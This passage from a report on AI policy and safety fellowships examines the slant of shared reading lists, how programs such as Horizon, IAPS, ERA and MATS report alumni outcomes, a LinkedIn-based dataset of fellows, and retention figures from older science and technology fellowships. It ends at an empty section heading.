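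Shared readings can also spread one group's priorities, and some of these syllabi are closely related. BASIS, a student group at Berkeley, adapted its policy fellowship from that of AISST, its counterpart at Harvard. Both begin with the first twelve and a half minutes of the same video on neural networks, which ILINA also uses. Specialists at GovAI and the University of Cambridge helped design an earlier version of BlueDot's course, according to AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*. Nie, in *AI Governance*, based a course at Sciences Po in Paris on BlueDot's 2023 curriculum, and the *Canadian AI Policy Course* cites BlueDot's course as an example of the minimum background that applicants need. Staff of Britain's National Health Service can also find a version on their learning site. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance for Policy Makers* (2025) describes it as an introduction to reducing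 "extreme risks."

Former fellows, including CERI's Oscar Delaney, also write some of the readings. BlueDot's third unit assigns *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues that compares broad plans for surviving the arrival of powerful AI. The report focuses on three risks: AI takeover, wars caused by competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a few hands. A newcomer who reads it, wins a fellowship and writes the next such report may never have to defend the choice of those risks to someone who would have chosen others.

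These courses include disagreement. An earlier version of BlueDot Impact's course, outlined in *Map it out*, has participants argue over whether to slow AI development and who should have the power to do it. Abungu asks whether people overstate the risks, and suggests skeptical pieces by Boaz Barak, Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell. But all three mandatory readings for that week are about how AI could be dangerous, so a busy participant could miss the skeptical arguments.

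The slant is therefore more likely to affect which questions people ask than which answers they give. BlueDot graduates may disagree strongly about export controls but still assume that the most advanced systems are the main problem, which leaves less time for privacy or discrimination. It is unclear how much the readings cause this, because people who apply for a course on AI safety are probably worried already, and nobody has published their opinions from before and after. R Street's slant is easier to correct for, because R Street tells congressional staff in its first sentence that they will get a market-oriented view.

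## Outcome figures that programs publish about themselves

Fellowship programs publish far more about where their alumni work than about what those alumni learned. Most of the figures are favorable, but they are hard to compare because each program defines success differently. When reading them, it helps to know whom the program counted, when it checked, what it accepted as success, and who is missing from the data.

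### Horizon's changing figures

Horizon has published enough to show why these questions matter. The table lists in order what Horizon told applicants in two annual calls (copied by PCDN and Binghamton University), what it told job seekers in the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), and what Founders Pledge reported in its evaluation. The evaluation is undated but refers to Antony Blinken as Secretary of State, so it probably predates late January 2025.

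| Date | Fellows who found a host | What alumni did next |
|---|---|---|
| Probably before late January 2025 | 100% | 100% stayed in policy and public service roles |
| Summer 2025 | 100% | 100% went to full-time policy and public service jobs or graduate programs; more than 90% went to full-time policy and government roles |
| January 2026 | 100% | "A large majority" stay in policy and public service careers |
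| Summer 2026 | "Nearly 100%" | Over 90% went to full-time policy and government roles |

Horizon published its 100% and 90% figures side by side in summer 2025, so the gap between them mainly reflects different definitions rather than a decline over time. The 100% figure includes people who went to graduate school, and Horizon names the Pardee RAND Graduate School as one destination. A policy doctorate may well lead to a government career, but students aren't filling government vacancies while they study.

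Even the stricter definition is fairly loose. If "policy" includes think tanks, as it usually does in Horizon's materials, a fellow who leaves a Senate committee for a think tank counts the same as one the committee hires. None of these statements gives the share of fellows who go on to work in government, which is needed to judge whether Horizon eases the government's shortage of technical staff.

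By summer 2026 the 100% claim about alumni had disappeared. Not much follows from this, since a single alumnus joining a company would have made the claim false, and it could also have been cut to shorten the text. Larger classes probably don't explain the change, because the 35 fellows of 2026 were only starting their placements that summer and weren't alumni yet.

Class size better explains the change in the placement rate. Horizon still advertised 100% in January 2026, and the new class was due to look for hosts in April and May. If one of its 35 fellows failed to find a host, the rate would be 97% for that class and about 99% for all fellows since 2022. Horizon has also started to call the figure a "matching rate." This may just be a change of wording, but a fellow who matched with an agency and then lost the job to a hiring freeze would have been matched but not placed.

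The harder job market would be the most important explanation. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *2025-2026 Impact Report*, the Trump administration removed hundreds of thousands of civil servants in the first year of its second term. Fellows who finished in 2025 may therefore have competed with experienced people who had just lost government jobs.

A figure of "over 90%" that covers all alumni since the program began could easily hide a recent drop in job placement. Suppose that 48 of the first 50 alumni found policy jobs but only 16 of the next 20 did. The rate has fallen from 96% to 80%, but the combined rate is still 91%.

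Horizon also doesn't say when it checked what alumni were doing. Those who "transitioned" to a policy role may have left it three months later. Its vaguest statement, that a large majority "stay," is the only one about lasting careers.

Higher pay may also make retention slightly lower in later classes than in the early ones. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that Horizon didn't want to pay so much that it attracted people who would refuse government salaries afterward. The base salary for most fellows was then $105,000, compared with $130,000 for 2027.

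### The Founders Pledge evaluation

Besides current and former Horizon fellows, Founders Pledge interviewed several other people in US policy. All of them vouched for Horizon's ability to secure good placements, and all the fellows planned to continue in public service.

Donors often have to back a program before its results are in. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge Horizon's effect on careers, but recommended the program to donors as one of the best bets for supporting new talent in the field. It argued that extra money could expand the program without simply replacing what other donors give.

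The interviews add less to Horizon's own figures than they might seem to. A plan to stay in public service is weaker evidence than a job held two years later. The 100% retention figure presumably also came from Horizon, in which case it isn't an independent count. The outside interviewees could have been more informative if they had worked with fellows and compared them with ordinary staff, but Founders Pledge reports only their views on placements.

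### Where twelve IAPS fellows went

IAPS published a more useful account of its first class, which finished in October 2024. The account, apparently from early 2025, describes what each of the 12 fellows did next. Several had more than one job or were still studying, so the table groups them by what seems to be their main next step.

| Sector | Fellows | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Think tank or nonprofit | 5 | Three at The Future Society, one at GovAI, and one due to join the AI Futures Project after a master's degree |
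| University or another fellowship | 3 | A PhD combined with a RAND fellowship; research with an Oxford institute; work at New York University alongside an affiliation with a think tank |
| Government or international body | 2 | The US cybersecurity agency and the UN disarmament office |
| Company | 1 | Responsible AI at Microsoft |
| Still looking | 1 | Seeking a job in UK AI policy |

The think-tank affiliation in the university row belongs to Tao Burga, who became a non-resident fellow at the Institute for Progress.

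The list covers all 12 fellows, which is rare, but the success rate still depends on how success is defined. Eleven fellows (92%) were working or studying in AI or policy. Two (17%) were mainly in government or an international body, and both had held those jobs before the fellowship. IAPS also describes Sumaya Nur Adan, who is in the university row, as a current adviser to the UK's science and technology department, but gives no start date. So no fellow clearly moved into government after the fellowship. That isn't a failure for a program that mostly trains researchers, but readers couldn't learn it from a figure like "over 90%".

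The individual entries also show how some fellows got their jobs. All three who joined The Future Society had worked on its projects during the fellowship. Amin Oueslati, a former McKinsey consultant, led its contribution to two working groups on the EU's code of practice for AI models, and The Future Society then hired Oueslati to represent it in the same groups. The fellowship very likely contributed to that hire.

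Others already had relevant experience before the program, so their staying in the field is little evidence of its effect. Jamie Bernardi had co-founded BlueDot Impact and been a GovAI fellow, and Christian Chung had spent more than a decade as a foreign affairs analyst for the US government.

### Lists of employers

GovAI's annual report for 2025 names Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among that year's destinations, and the call for its London fellowship adds Anthropic, OpenAI, RAND and several universities. These lists show applicants which careers are possible, but not how common they are. They also reflect a different idea of success from Horizon's, since a Horizon fellow who joined OpenAI would presumably fall outside "policy and government."

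Job counts capture some outcomes poorly. A founder counts as one job, however many people the new organization employs. Alumni of GovAI's programs, for example, launched Trajectory Labs, which builds safety evaluations for AI companies, and the Safe AI Forum, which convenes international dialogues.

ERA reports that it has supported more than 200 fellows. Its alumni page names 27 of them, fewer than one in seven, and gives their employers. Four of the 27 work at government AI institutes, three in Britain and one in the United States. ERA chose these 27 because they work on reducing risks from the most advanced AI, so the page can't show how many of the other fellows do such work.

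ERA's earlier post profiling six alumni is more informative in some ways. ERA warned that the six were neither a representative sample nor proof of its impact. One of them, Charlie Harrison, was unsure about staying in the field. Another, Sarah Weiler, studied nuclear risk as a fellow and then analyzed conflict risks for the European Commission. Her work there fits almost any definition of public service, but she isn't among the 27, probably because ERA has since narrowed its work to AI.

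The date of a check can matter just as much. In the earlier post, Claire Dennis was looking for work at the UN and in the US government. An older version of ERA's alumni page lists Dennis at GovAI. The current profile lists Microsoft, although the list of employers on the same page still includes GovAI. Depending on the date, Dennis could count as a job seeker, a think-tank researcher or a company employee.

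TechCongress placed 14 fellows in 2025, and five 2025 fellows became full-time congressional staff, a rate of roughly 36%. That is well below Horizon's 90%, but it counts only jobs in Congress, not those at agencies or think tanks. Talos instead cites hosts that have taken fellows in every class since 2022. A host's decision to keep taking fellows is better evidence than its praise, though it risks little by accepting another fellow whose salary someone else pays.

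### First jobs and testimonials

Programs' own reports are still the best source on fellows' first jobs. Staff know exactly who took part, whereas an outside count such as *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* can include only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. They also know who supervised whom and which introduction led to an interview.

They can also describe work that was useful regardless of what the fellow did next, which retention figures don't measure. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy about an early Horizon fellow who helped run the health department's free COVID test and mask program, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff.

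Surveys of alumni are weaker when many people don't reply. MATS, the AI safety research program, at least makes the problem visible: utilistrutil (2024), in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, reports that 46% of alumni from its first four programs completed a survey. If *r* is the share who reply and *s* is the success rate among them, the true rate for all alumni lies between these limits:

lowest = *r* × *s*

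highest = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*)

If 46% of people respond to a survey and 80% of those respondents report success, the success rate among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 37% to 91%. It is probably below 80%, because people with good news are more likely to answer. According to an analysis of a later MATS survey, its 123 respondents were heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni.

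Testimonials have a different problem, which is that they don't show whether a fellow would have entered the field anyway. Iyngkarran Kumar, a 2023 fellow, told ERA it was "highly likely that I would not be working in my current position" without the fellowship. Kumar credited the contacts made in Cambridge and may well be right about that particular job. But Kumar might have found another job in the same field, having already spent most of two years studying AI risk, organized a reading group on it and written a dissertation on the inner workings of neural networks.

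Collecting more testimonials wouldn't solve this, because they all come from participants, not from people like the finalists whom The People Lab compared with fellows from four other programs.

### What a good outcome report would contain

Harvard Kennedy School's published figures are close to a good model. The school reports that 84% of its 607 graduates of 2025 had settled by November of that year, and it defines "settled." It also gives a breakdown by sector: 34% public, 24% nonprofit, 38% private and 3% unspecified. Its other figures are easier to believe because it reports that more graduates entered the private sector than the public one, an unflattering result for a school of government.

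A fellowship could do much the same on a page for each class, giving:

- how many people accepted a place, found a host and finished the program
- what they did before the fellowship, and one and three years after it
- separate figures for government, think tanks, companies and graduate study
- how many were looking for work, and how many the program couldn't reach
- how many had also done another AI fellowship
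- the same follow-up for finalists

Most of this should take little extra work, because some programs already collect outcome data. The Horizon Institute for Public Service advertised in January 2026 for someone to help measure outcomes and survey fellows, mentors and hiring managers, and ERA was already working on an internal impact evaluation after its 2023 program. Rejected finalists are harder to follow, since they have little reason to answer a program's emails three years later.

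## Counting alumni from public profiles

Outsiders can track fellows' careers without waiting for programs to publish better figures, because many fellows list their fellowships and later jobs on LinkedIn. Christopher Clay, a maths student at Bristol, used these profiles to build a dataset of 647 current and former fellows from nine AI safety and governance fellowships. The dataset gives a fairly good idea of how often people do more than one fellowship. Clay's other main finding, that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, is much less reliable.

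### How Clay built the dataset

Three of the nine programs, GovAI, IAPS and Talos, are mainly about governance. ERA and Pivotal cover both governance and technical research, while MATS, Apart and PIBBSS are mostly technical. The ninth, Tarbell, is for journalists. Clay looked for "late-stage" fellowships, meaning those that could lead directly to a job, and admits the choice was somewhat arbitrary.

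The work began as a summer project, apparently at Impact Research Groups, an eight-week program for students in London. It probably began in 2025, because the dataset includes IAPS fellows and the first IAPS class finished in October 2024.

Clay went through the profiles by hand to see which other fellowships people had done, and whether these came before or after. Clay produced the job figures more quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and then judging by eye whether each person worked in AI safety. When a reader asked how this was defined, Clay said there was no formal definition. Clay describes the job figures as "directional" and expects them to be roughly right.

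The dataset includes only people who mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay estimates that the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni, and the programs' own totals allow a rough check. MATS counts 446 fellows, of whom Clay found 218, or 49%. ERA has supported more than 200, so Clay's 84 profiles are at most 42% of them. The Talos Network counts 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, and Clay's 62 Talos profiles would be 75% of them, although some may belong to people who were still fellows at the time. The estimate seems reasonable on average, but coverage evidently varies a lot between programs.

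### How many people do more than one

Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty (12.4%) had done one before the program that put them in the dataset, and 72 (11.1%) had done one after it. The table gives the programs most relevant to policy.

| Program | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after | Either | Profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) | 24 (20.3%) | 118 |
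| ERA | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) | 25 (29.8%) | 84 |
| Pivotal | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) | 17 (25.4%) | 67 |
| Talos | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) | 20 (32.3%) | 62 |
| IAPS | 4 (33.3%) | 0 | 4 (33.3%) | 12 |
| All nine programs | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) | 139 (21.5%) | 647 |

Together, the three governance programs have 48 repeat fellows among 192 profiles, or 25%. This is slightly above the overall rate, but the difference may be due to double counting. The rows for all nine programs add up to 665 rather than 647, presumably because some people who did two programs appear in both rows. If 11 people appear twice among the three governance programs, the true figure would be 37 of 181, or about 20%.

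ERA's fellows were twice as likely to do another fellowship afterward as to have done one before, the largest imbalance of any program in the table. Clay therefore called ERA a feeder for other programs, but was surprised by the result because he considers it about as prestigious and competitive as most of the others. One person who had applied to several programs replied that GovAI and MATS seemed to want more senior people than ERA, Pivotal or Talos. This fits ERA's history, since most of the 2022 fellows at its predecessor were undergraduates. An undergraduate still has to finish a degree after a summer at ERA, and may well do another fellowship before looking for a permanent job.

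IAPS has the highest percentage, but it rests on four people. One more or one fewer would move it by eight points.

Clay also counted direct links, where someone went straight from one program to another. GovAI had 13 with ERA, nine with IAPS, seven with Talos and four with Pivotal. No pair of programs had more than 13, even though MATS, which also had 13 with another program, has almost twice as many profiles as GovAI.

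These numbers are hard to reconcile with the table. Only four people in the IAPS row did any other fellowship, so it is unclear how IAPS could have nine links with GovAI alone. GovAI's four sets of links add up to 33, but only 24 of its alumni did another fellowship. Clay may have counted some moves twice, once from each program's list, or included GovAI alumni who mention IAPS but are missing from the IAPS row. Either way, the links are better evidence that GovAI is near the center of this network than of how many people moved.

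### Is a second fellowship a waste?

Clay thought it inefficient that over 10% of alumni went on to another fellowship, since none of these programs is designed to be much more advanced than the rest. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a 2026 forum post, also lists "fellowship hopping" among the leaks in the system, although its author is unsure how serious many of those leaks are. The best argument for this view is that places are scarce. If a program accepts 3% to 5% of its applicants, a former fellow who gets in takes a place from a newcomer, who would probably learn more from the introductory weeks.

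Most people who replied to Clay on this point were less worried. One compared fellowships to the internships undergraduates do at several companies before graduating, and reported that about 10% of each MATS class had done MATS before. Another saw a fellowship as money and mentorship for people changing careers, and thought it natural that some would need three months and others six.

The second reply is persuasive because of how programs treat extensions. Most recent Pivotal fellows stayed on after the first nine weeks, some for up to six months. In Clay's dataset, an extended fellowship counts as one, while three months at Pivotal followed by three at GovAI count as two. Someone who does both programs has had no more training than someone who extends, but has met twice as many potential employers.

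It would be more worrying if people were doing fellowship after fellowship. The totals show that at least 13 people, or 2%, did another fellowship both before and after the program that put them in the dataset, because 80 plus 72 is 13 more than 139. This count misses anyone who did two or more beforehand, but it doesn't suggest that many people are stuck doing fellowships.

The figures for later fellowships are also probably too low. Some people in the dataset were still on their first fellowship, and others had only just finished. GovAI had a record 74 fellows in 2025, few of whom would have had time for another program by that summer. Earlier fellowships are easy to miss because people tend to leave less competitive programs off their profiles once they have something more impressive to list.

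In another reply, someone asked how many people return mainly for the money. If many do, a small grant to finish a paper would help them more than another set of introductory seminars, and it would free their place for someone else. Others may be waiting for a job. A commenter on the pipelines post argued that an organization that gets 300 to 500 applications for a position turns away many people about as good as the one it hires, and that some of them eventually give up and leave the field. People in this position take a second fellowship because jobs are scarce, and limiting repeat fellowships would only make them leave sooner.

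LinkedIn profiles don't show whether someone who did two fellowships in a row changed subjects or failed to find work. Programs could find out by asking returning fellows which jobs they applied for in between. On the current evidence, most second fellowships look like ordinary career exploration.

### Do 80% really stay in the field?

The 80% figure applies only to the people Clay found, but the method used earlier for surveys with missing replies works here too. If Clay found half of all alumni, the 80% of that group who still work in AI safety make up 40% of all alumni. The true share is then 40% if everyone Clay missed has left the field, and 90% if they have all stayed.

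If the profiles cover only a third of alumni, 27% of all alumni are known to have stayed and 67% are missing, so the true share who stayed could be anywhere from 27% to 93%. The middle column below assumes that the missing alumni stayed at half the rate of those Clay found.

| Profiles cover | No missing alumni stayed | 40% of them stayed | All of them stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of alumni | 40% | 60% | 90% |
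| A third of alumni | 27% | 53% | 93% |

The extremes are very unlikely, but the true share is probably below 80%, because people who left the field are easier to miss. A former fellow who now teaches chemistry or works at a bank has less reason to list a ten-week AI safety program, which most colleagues won't recognize, than someone applying for jobs at think tanks. One reader made this point about the 228 MATS fellows missing from the dataset. The reader added that very senior people might also remove a fellowship to get fewer messages from strangers, but thought this was less common.

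Including current fellows could also raise the figure. They are working on AI safety almost by definition, so it would be a mistake to count them as having stayed.

Clay found it encouraging that the result matched MATS's own retention rate, which is also about 80%. The match is weaker support than it looks, because MATS fellows are a third of the dataset and the two figures partly describe the same people. The figures may also cover different periods. One MATS announcement gives the 80% only for alumni who graduated before 2025, who have had more time to find jobs. Clay conceded that it would be surprising if the other programs all did as well as MATS.

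Talos has counted its own alumni and reports a lower figure, saying that 58 of 83 (70%) moved into roles that directly contribute to AI policy and safety. The figure is self-reported in a fundraising post and doesn't show how many alumni are still in those roles, but Talos appears to have divided by all its alumni rather than only those with a usable LinkedIn page.

The definition of "working in AI safety" could easily matter as much as the missing people. In the MATS alumni survey that utilistrutil analyzed, 49% of respondents were working or interning on AI alignment or control, which roughly means getting AI systems to do what people intend and limiting the damage if they don't. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Some independent researchers have a grant and a clear plan, while others are between jobs. Assuming nobody chose both answers, retention was 78% if independent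 research counts and 49% if it doesn't.

Jobs at AI companies are also hard to classify. One reader thought the biggest unanswered question was how many alumni now work for the companies building the most advanced AI, and Clay estimated about 30 people, or 4.5%, not counting those explicitly on safety teams. Some donors would consider these jobs worse than leaving the field. Governance fellows' jobs are even harder to classify, since someone on OpenAI's policy team might be explaining safety rules to the company or lobbying against them. Clay also found that most alumni working in AI safety were at nonprofits.

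### Careers in government

Horizon, TechCongress and RAND are missing from the dataset. Horizon's more than 100 fellows and alumni and TechCongress's about 140 fellows together outnumber the 192 profiles from GovAI, IAPS and Talos. Talos is the only one of the nine that mainly places people in policy organizations, and most of its known hosts are European think tanks.

The dataset therefore offers very little evidence about whether fellowships bring people into government. Adding the missing programs wouldn't fully solve this, because Clay classified people by whether they work in AI safety, which is the wrong test for a placement fellowship. The former TechCongress fellow on Representative Schakowsky's staff would probably count as having left the field, because their portfolio is much broader than AI, even though the fellowship succeeded in its purpose of bringing a technologist into Congress.

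LinkedIn may also be a poorer source for government careers. People in national security jobs often keep their profiles vague, and a line such as "policy adviser, US government" doesn't show whether the job involves AI.

### Newer tracking efforts

Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that runs training programs for people entering AI safety, used AI more heavily to trace its alumni. It had an AI agent search for former participants in full-time AI safety jobs, and a person then checked each match. This process identified about 80 people at what Kairos considers core AI safety organizations.

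Kairos calls this a conservative estimate, and it probably is, because checking the people the agent found removes false matches but doesn't add anyone the agent missed. Kairos also doesn't say how many people it searched for, so readers can't calculate a retention rate from the 80. That number must be large, because one of its programs alone expected to accept well over 500 people in its latest round.

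Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a shared database of program participants and job applicants, with several organizations in the United States. People can see everything on their own profile, add to it, and opt out at any time. Kairos' job advertisement *Head of Talent Operations* names MATS, GovAI and Horizon among the programs that could use the database. Kairos hopes the database will eventually help track the effects of training programs too. If Horizon took part, researchers could compare its alumni with GovAI's on the same terms for the first time.

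However, Talent Commons is mainly a hiring tool, so a person looking for an AI policy job will keep their profile up to date, while someone who has moved into banking will probably let it lapse or opt out. The database could then have the same bias as LinkedIn, unless Kairos publishes how many people from each class have left it.

Coefficient Giving could improve matters by making a standard alumni follow-up a condition of its grants. It is a large funder and has given Kairos $50 million for two years. After a recent round of grants for career programs, it reported that applicants monitored their outcomes in a wide range of ways, and it is considering a project to set clearer standards.

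### How to do a better count

A better count would start with a complete list of the people who began each class, so that people who later edit their profiles are still counted. Outsiders can already build some of these lists, because IAPS publishes its fellows' names and biographies by year and TechCongress does much the same. A program that doesn't publish names could give researchers the size of each class, which would at least show how many people they had failed to find.

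The researchers would then look everyone up at fixed intervals after the fellowship, so that someone who finished last month doesn't count the same as someone who has spent four years at an agency. Clay suggests using the existing dataset to measure retention at one, two and three years.

Each job needs two codes. One is for the type of employer, with AI companies separate from other companies. The other is for the subject of the work, which could be AI policy, technical AI safety, other policy or something else. A donor who cares about AI risk and one who cares about expertise in Congress could then calculate different success rates from the same data.

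The coding rules also have to define what counts as a fellowship. One member of the 2026 IAPS class, the Marine Corps pilot Fabio Garcia, had already done an AI fellowship run by MIT and the Air Force, where he built AI tools to speed up the process for setting military requirements. That fellowship has little to do with AI safety as Clay probably meant it. IAPS also reported that one member of its first class went on to combine a PhD with a RAND fellowship, yet none of Clay's 12 IAPS profiles shows a later fellowship. That person may not be among the 12, or Clay may not have counted RAND.

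Two people should code the jobs separately, without knowing which program each person attended. Simple agreement between them would be misleading, because two coders who each put 80% of alumni in AI safety would agree on 68% of cases by chance. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agreed on 90% of cases, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. That is decent, but it would leave a fair number of jobs in dispute. AI agents could do much of the searching and a first round of coding, provided someone checks a random sample of the people they classed as having left.

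Researchers can narrow the wide ranges above without finding all the missing alumni. For example, a program might have 100 alumni, of whom 50 have usable profiles and 40 are known from those profiles to be still in the field. The researchers could pick 20 of the other 50 at random and track them down through emails and former mentors. If eight of the 20 are still in the field, the best estimate is 40% for the missing group and 60% for the whole program. The margin of error for the whole program is about eight percentage points either way, whereas with the profiles alone the figure could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. A part-time assistant could probably do the search in a few weeks, but the method only works if they find nearly all of the 20.

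All this involves compiling career histories of people who may not have agreed to it. Clay shares the raw data only on request and approves each requester, which is sensible for a volunteer project. Programs can do better by asking for consent on the application form, since people are most likely to read a program's emails when they are applying, and by telling applicants what they will collect and for how long. Researchers should store names separately from job codes and let people withdraw.

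Publishing only totals isn't always enough to protect people. If a class of 12 has one fellow at a technology company, or one who is unemployed, anyone with the class list can work out who that is. Small programs would need to combine several years before publishing a breakdown. For fellows in intelligence or defense work, it may be safer to record only that they work in government.

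## What older science and technology fellowships show about careers

AI policy fellowships are too new to show what their alumni do over a whole career, but some older programs have sent scientists into government since the 1970s, and others have sent technologists since the early 2010s. Fewer alumni of these older programs stayed than one would expect from the AI programs' figures, though much of the difference comes from how alumni were counted.

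### Fifty years of scientists in government

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) started its Science & Technology Policy Fellowships in 1973 with seven fellows in congressional offices, according to AAAS's *Program History*. One of them, Jessica Tuchman Mathews, was a young biochemist who wanted to see what life outside academia was like. She says in Pennisi's *Science Fellows Lend Expertise While Learning Politics* that the fellows' arrival more than doubled the number of PhDs working in Congress. Sixteen years later, Mathews was still working in Washington.

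Today's fellows serve for a year in an executive agency, in Congress or at the Federal Judicial Center. They must be US citizens with a doctorate, or with a master's degree in engineering and at least three years of professional experience. Scientific societies pay for many of the congressional fellows. The American Physical Society, for example, pays its fellows $88,992 plus allowances, according to its *Congressional Science Fellowship* page.

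Agency placements are more complicated. A contractor's final report for USAID, the foreign aid agency, covers 133 fellows who served there between 2018 and 2022. USAID funded and mentored the fellows, the contractor employed them, and AAAS recruited and trained them. They could stay for up to two years. When USAID changed contractors, some fellows complained of losing benefits and getting few answers. Permanent civil servants would not have had to worry about a change of contractor.

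Three former fellows score each AAAS application. About three candidates for each place then go to a selection committee, which interviews about two of them. Those who pass become fellows only if an agency makes them an offer. The placement rate for agency fellows is therefore 100% by definition, and comparing it with Horizon's would be pointless.

The program took about 140 new fellows in 2006 and had a class of 281 in 2024–25. AAAS's *Stay Involved* lists 4,268 alumni and 5,605 placements, about 1.3 per person, so perhaps three in ten alumni did a second year.

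### How many AAAS fellows stayed in policy

With so many alumni, AAAS could answer most of the questions that the AI programs can't. The figures it publishes are surprisingly rough.

| Source | Who and when | Stayed in policy | Went back | Did something new | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics Today, 2006 | Congressional fellows "over the years" | About a third | About a third, to academia | About a third | None given |
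| AAAS's FAQ, as quoted by 80,000 Hours | Fellows in the year after the program | 40–50% | 20–25%, to their previous sector | 20–25% | None given |
| AAAS's alumni careers page | Fellows after the program | About half | About a quarter, to their field | About a quarter | None given |

The oldest figures come from Physics Today's *Congressional fellows bridge science and policy* (2006). The most detailed are in the FAQ that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, quotes in its guide to the program. AAAS's *Alumni Career & Peer Support Resources* gives a simpler version of the same split.

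The FAQ explicitly counts policy jobs outside the federal government. The lower ends of its three ranges add up to 80%, so as many as a fifth of fellows could be missing from the breakdown. The breakdown also doesn't separate research from industry, so a chemist who returned to a drug company is in the same group as one who returned to a university lab.

Congressional fellows may stay in policy less often than agency fellows, which would explain why the 2006 figure is lower. An agency can keep a fellow for a second year and then hire them. USAID hired several of its fellows directly, although the contractor's report doesn't give an exact number. According to the report, many second-year fellows left early to start their next job.

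AAAS has surveyed its alumni too. Its *About Alumni* page reports that 76% continued to advocate for specific policies, 88% gained lasting professional connections and 84% translate scientific content to address complex problems. These results don't show what jobs alumni hold, and a chemistry professor who occasionally writes to a senator could be in all three groups. The page gives neither a date nor a response rate for the survey.

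Nonresponse could be a problem in surveys of a program this old. Before a survey in 2019, AAAS's *May June 2019 Fellowship Focus* (2019) told alumni to watch for a message asking them to update their email addresses. AAAS also keeps a "Lost List" of former fellows it can no longer reach. Fellows who returned to the lab and left policy behind are probably overrepresented on it.

"Policy" also covers a wide range of jobs. The American Geosciences Institute has sponsored 24 congressional fellows since 1998. Some returned to academia. *The AGI Fisher Congressional Fellows Program* (Wunsch and Keane, 2022) lists the others as lobbyists, industry representatives, nonprofit leaders, permanent congressional staff and senior officials in federal agencies, but doesn't give the number in each group.

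A count taken after one year also misses people who change direction later. Physics Today traced four congressional fellows from the class of 2005–06. Two were doing research at a policy institute near Washington; one had started another fellowship, at the Forest Service, and was still considering a return to academia; and the fourth was looking for a technology job in San Francisco. Rachel Radell-Harris, a fellow in Senator Dianne Feinstein's office in 2007–08, eventually became mayor of Auburn, California, and called the fellowship an important stepping stone. AAAS chose to feature her, so her example shows only that such careers happen. No AI fellowship has existed long enough to produce one.

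### What the 17% figure measures

Sarah Schacht, who later became a senior fellow at the Data Foundation, found a much lower retention rate in three programs for technologists, according to the foundation's *Retrospective on Government Innovation Fellowships* (2025). Two of the programs, Code for America and FUSE Corps, worked mainly with local governments. The third, the Presidential Innovation Fellows program, put experienced technologists into federal agencies.

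Schacht covered fellowship classes from as early as 2011 up to 2019. According to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*, 76 of 438 fellows (17%) were still working in government two jobs after the fellowship. The rate was 20% for the Presidential Innovation Fellows, 17% for FUSE Corps and 16% for Code for America.

Some of the 83% may have stayed in government after their fellowships ended. For example, a Code for America fellow who worked for a city for four years and then joined a nonprofit that advises cities would not be counted among the 76, despite having spent longer in government than the average congressional staffer spends on Capitol Hill.

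FedManager doesn't explain how Schacht classified people who never had a second job. Someone who joined an agency after the fellowship and stayed for eight years has shown the loyalty these programs want. If Schacht counted such people as having left, 17% is too low.

The true rate could be higher or lower than 17% because some fellows couldn't be traced. Schacht relied on LinkedIn, résumé sites and other self-reported information, and noted a "surprising number" of fellows with no public trace online within a year. If, for example, the 438 include 88 people whom Schacht couldn't find, the rate among the other 350 would be 22%. If Schacht instead left the untraceable fellows out of the total and most of them had gone into the private sector, the true rate would be below 17%.

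Retention figures for the Presidential Innovation Fellows program depend heavily on how retention is defined. Schacht's figure is 20%. In 2018, six years after the program launched, FedScoop reported that more than a third of participants had stayed on. The program's own *PIF Fellows Reflect On Experiences* (March 2025) claimed that over 50% of alumni "continue in or return to government."

All three can be true. Kaeli Yuen was a fellow at the Department of Veterans Affairs, spent several years in the private sector, then returned to join the department's AI team. Yuen is part of the 50% but did not stay on after the fellowship, and would be in Schacht's 17% only if the government job was the second job after the fellowship. The program's figure also covers six more years in which fellows could have returned.

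### Why the AI programs report so much more

Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into policy and government roles, more than five times Schacht's figure. Most of that gap could exist even if the two groups were equally committed to government.

Suppose a fellowship program has 100 alumni. Their first jobs afterward are in government for 45, think tanks for 45 and companies for ten. When they next change jobs, a third of those in government leave it and no one else joins government. The program can truthfully report that 90% went into policy and government roles, while a count of those in government in their second job would give 30%. Missing LinkedIn profiles could easily reduce that to 25%.

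Some of the gap is probably real, though. Schacht suggests fellows left partly because programs advertised a "tour of duty," which attracted people who wanted a career break or a change of direction. Horizon instead chooses people willing to work for public-sector salaries in the long run. Schacht also thought government work wore people out, and that some fellows used the program's open-source code to start businesses. About 20% of fellows became government vendors within two years, slightly more than the share still in government two jobs later.

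These explanations are untested, and Schacht called for more research. The most useful one for AI programs is that many fellows who want to stay start looking for jobs too late. According to Schacht, they should start six to eight months before the fellowship ends, but many don't know this. For an early-career TechCongress fellow on a ten-month term that begins in January, that means March or April, when some fellows are still choosing an office. TechCongress starts job-search preparation halfway through, about five months before the end. Starting earlier would take little extra effort, even if it feels odd to ask fellows about their next job in their first week.

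Schacht also recommended a waiting period before former fellows can sell to the government. This may become more relevant to AI, since a fellow who spends a year advising an agency on how to test models would be well placed to start a company that tests them. But a waiting period could deter good applicants, and an agency with no testers of its own might want to buy from a former fellow who understands its needs.

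### What happened to the federal route in 2025

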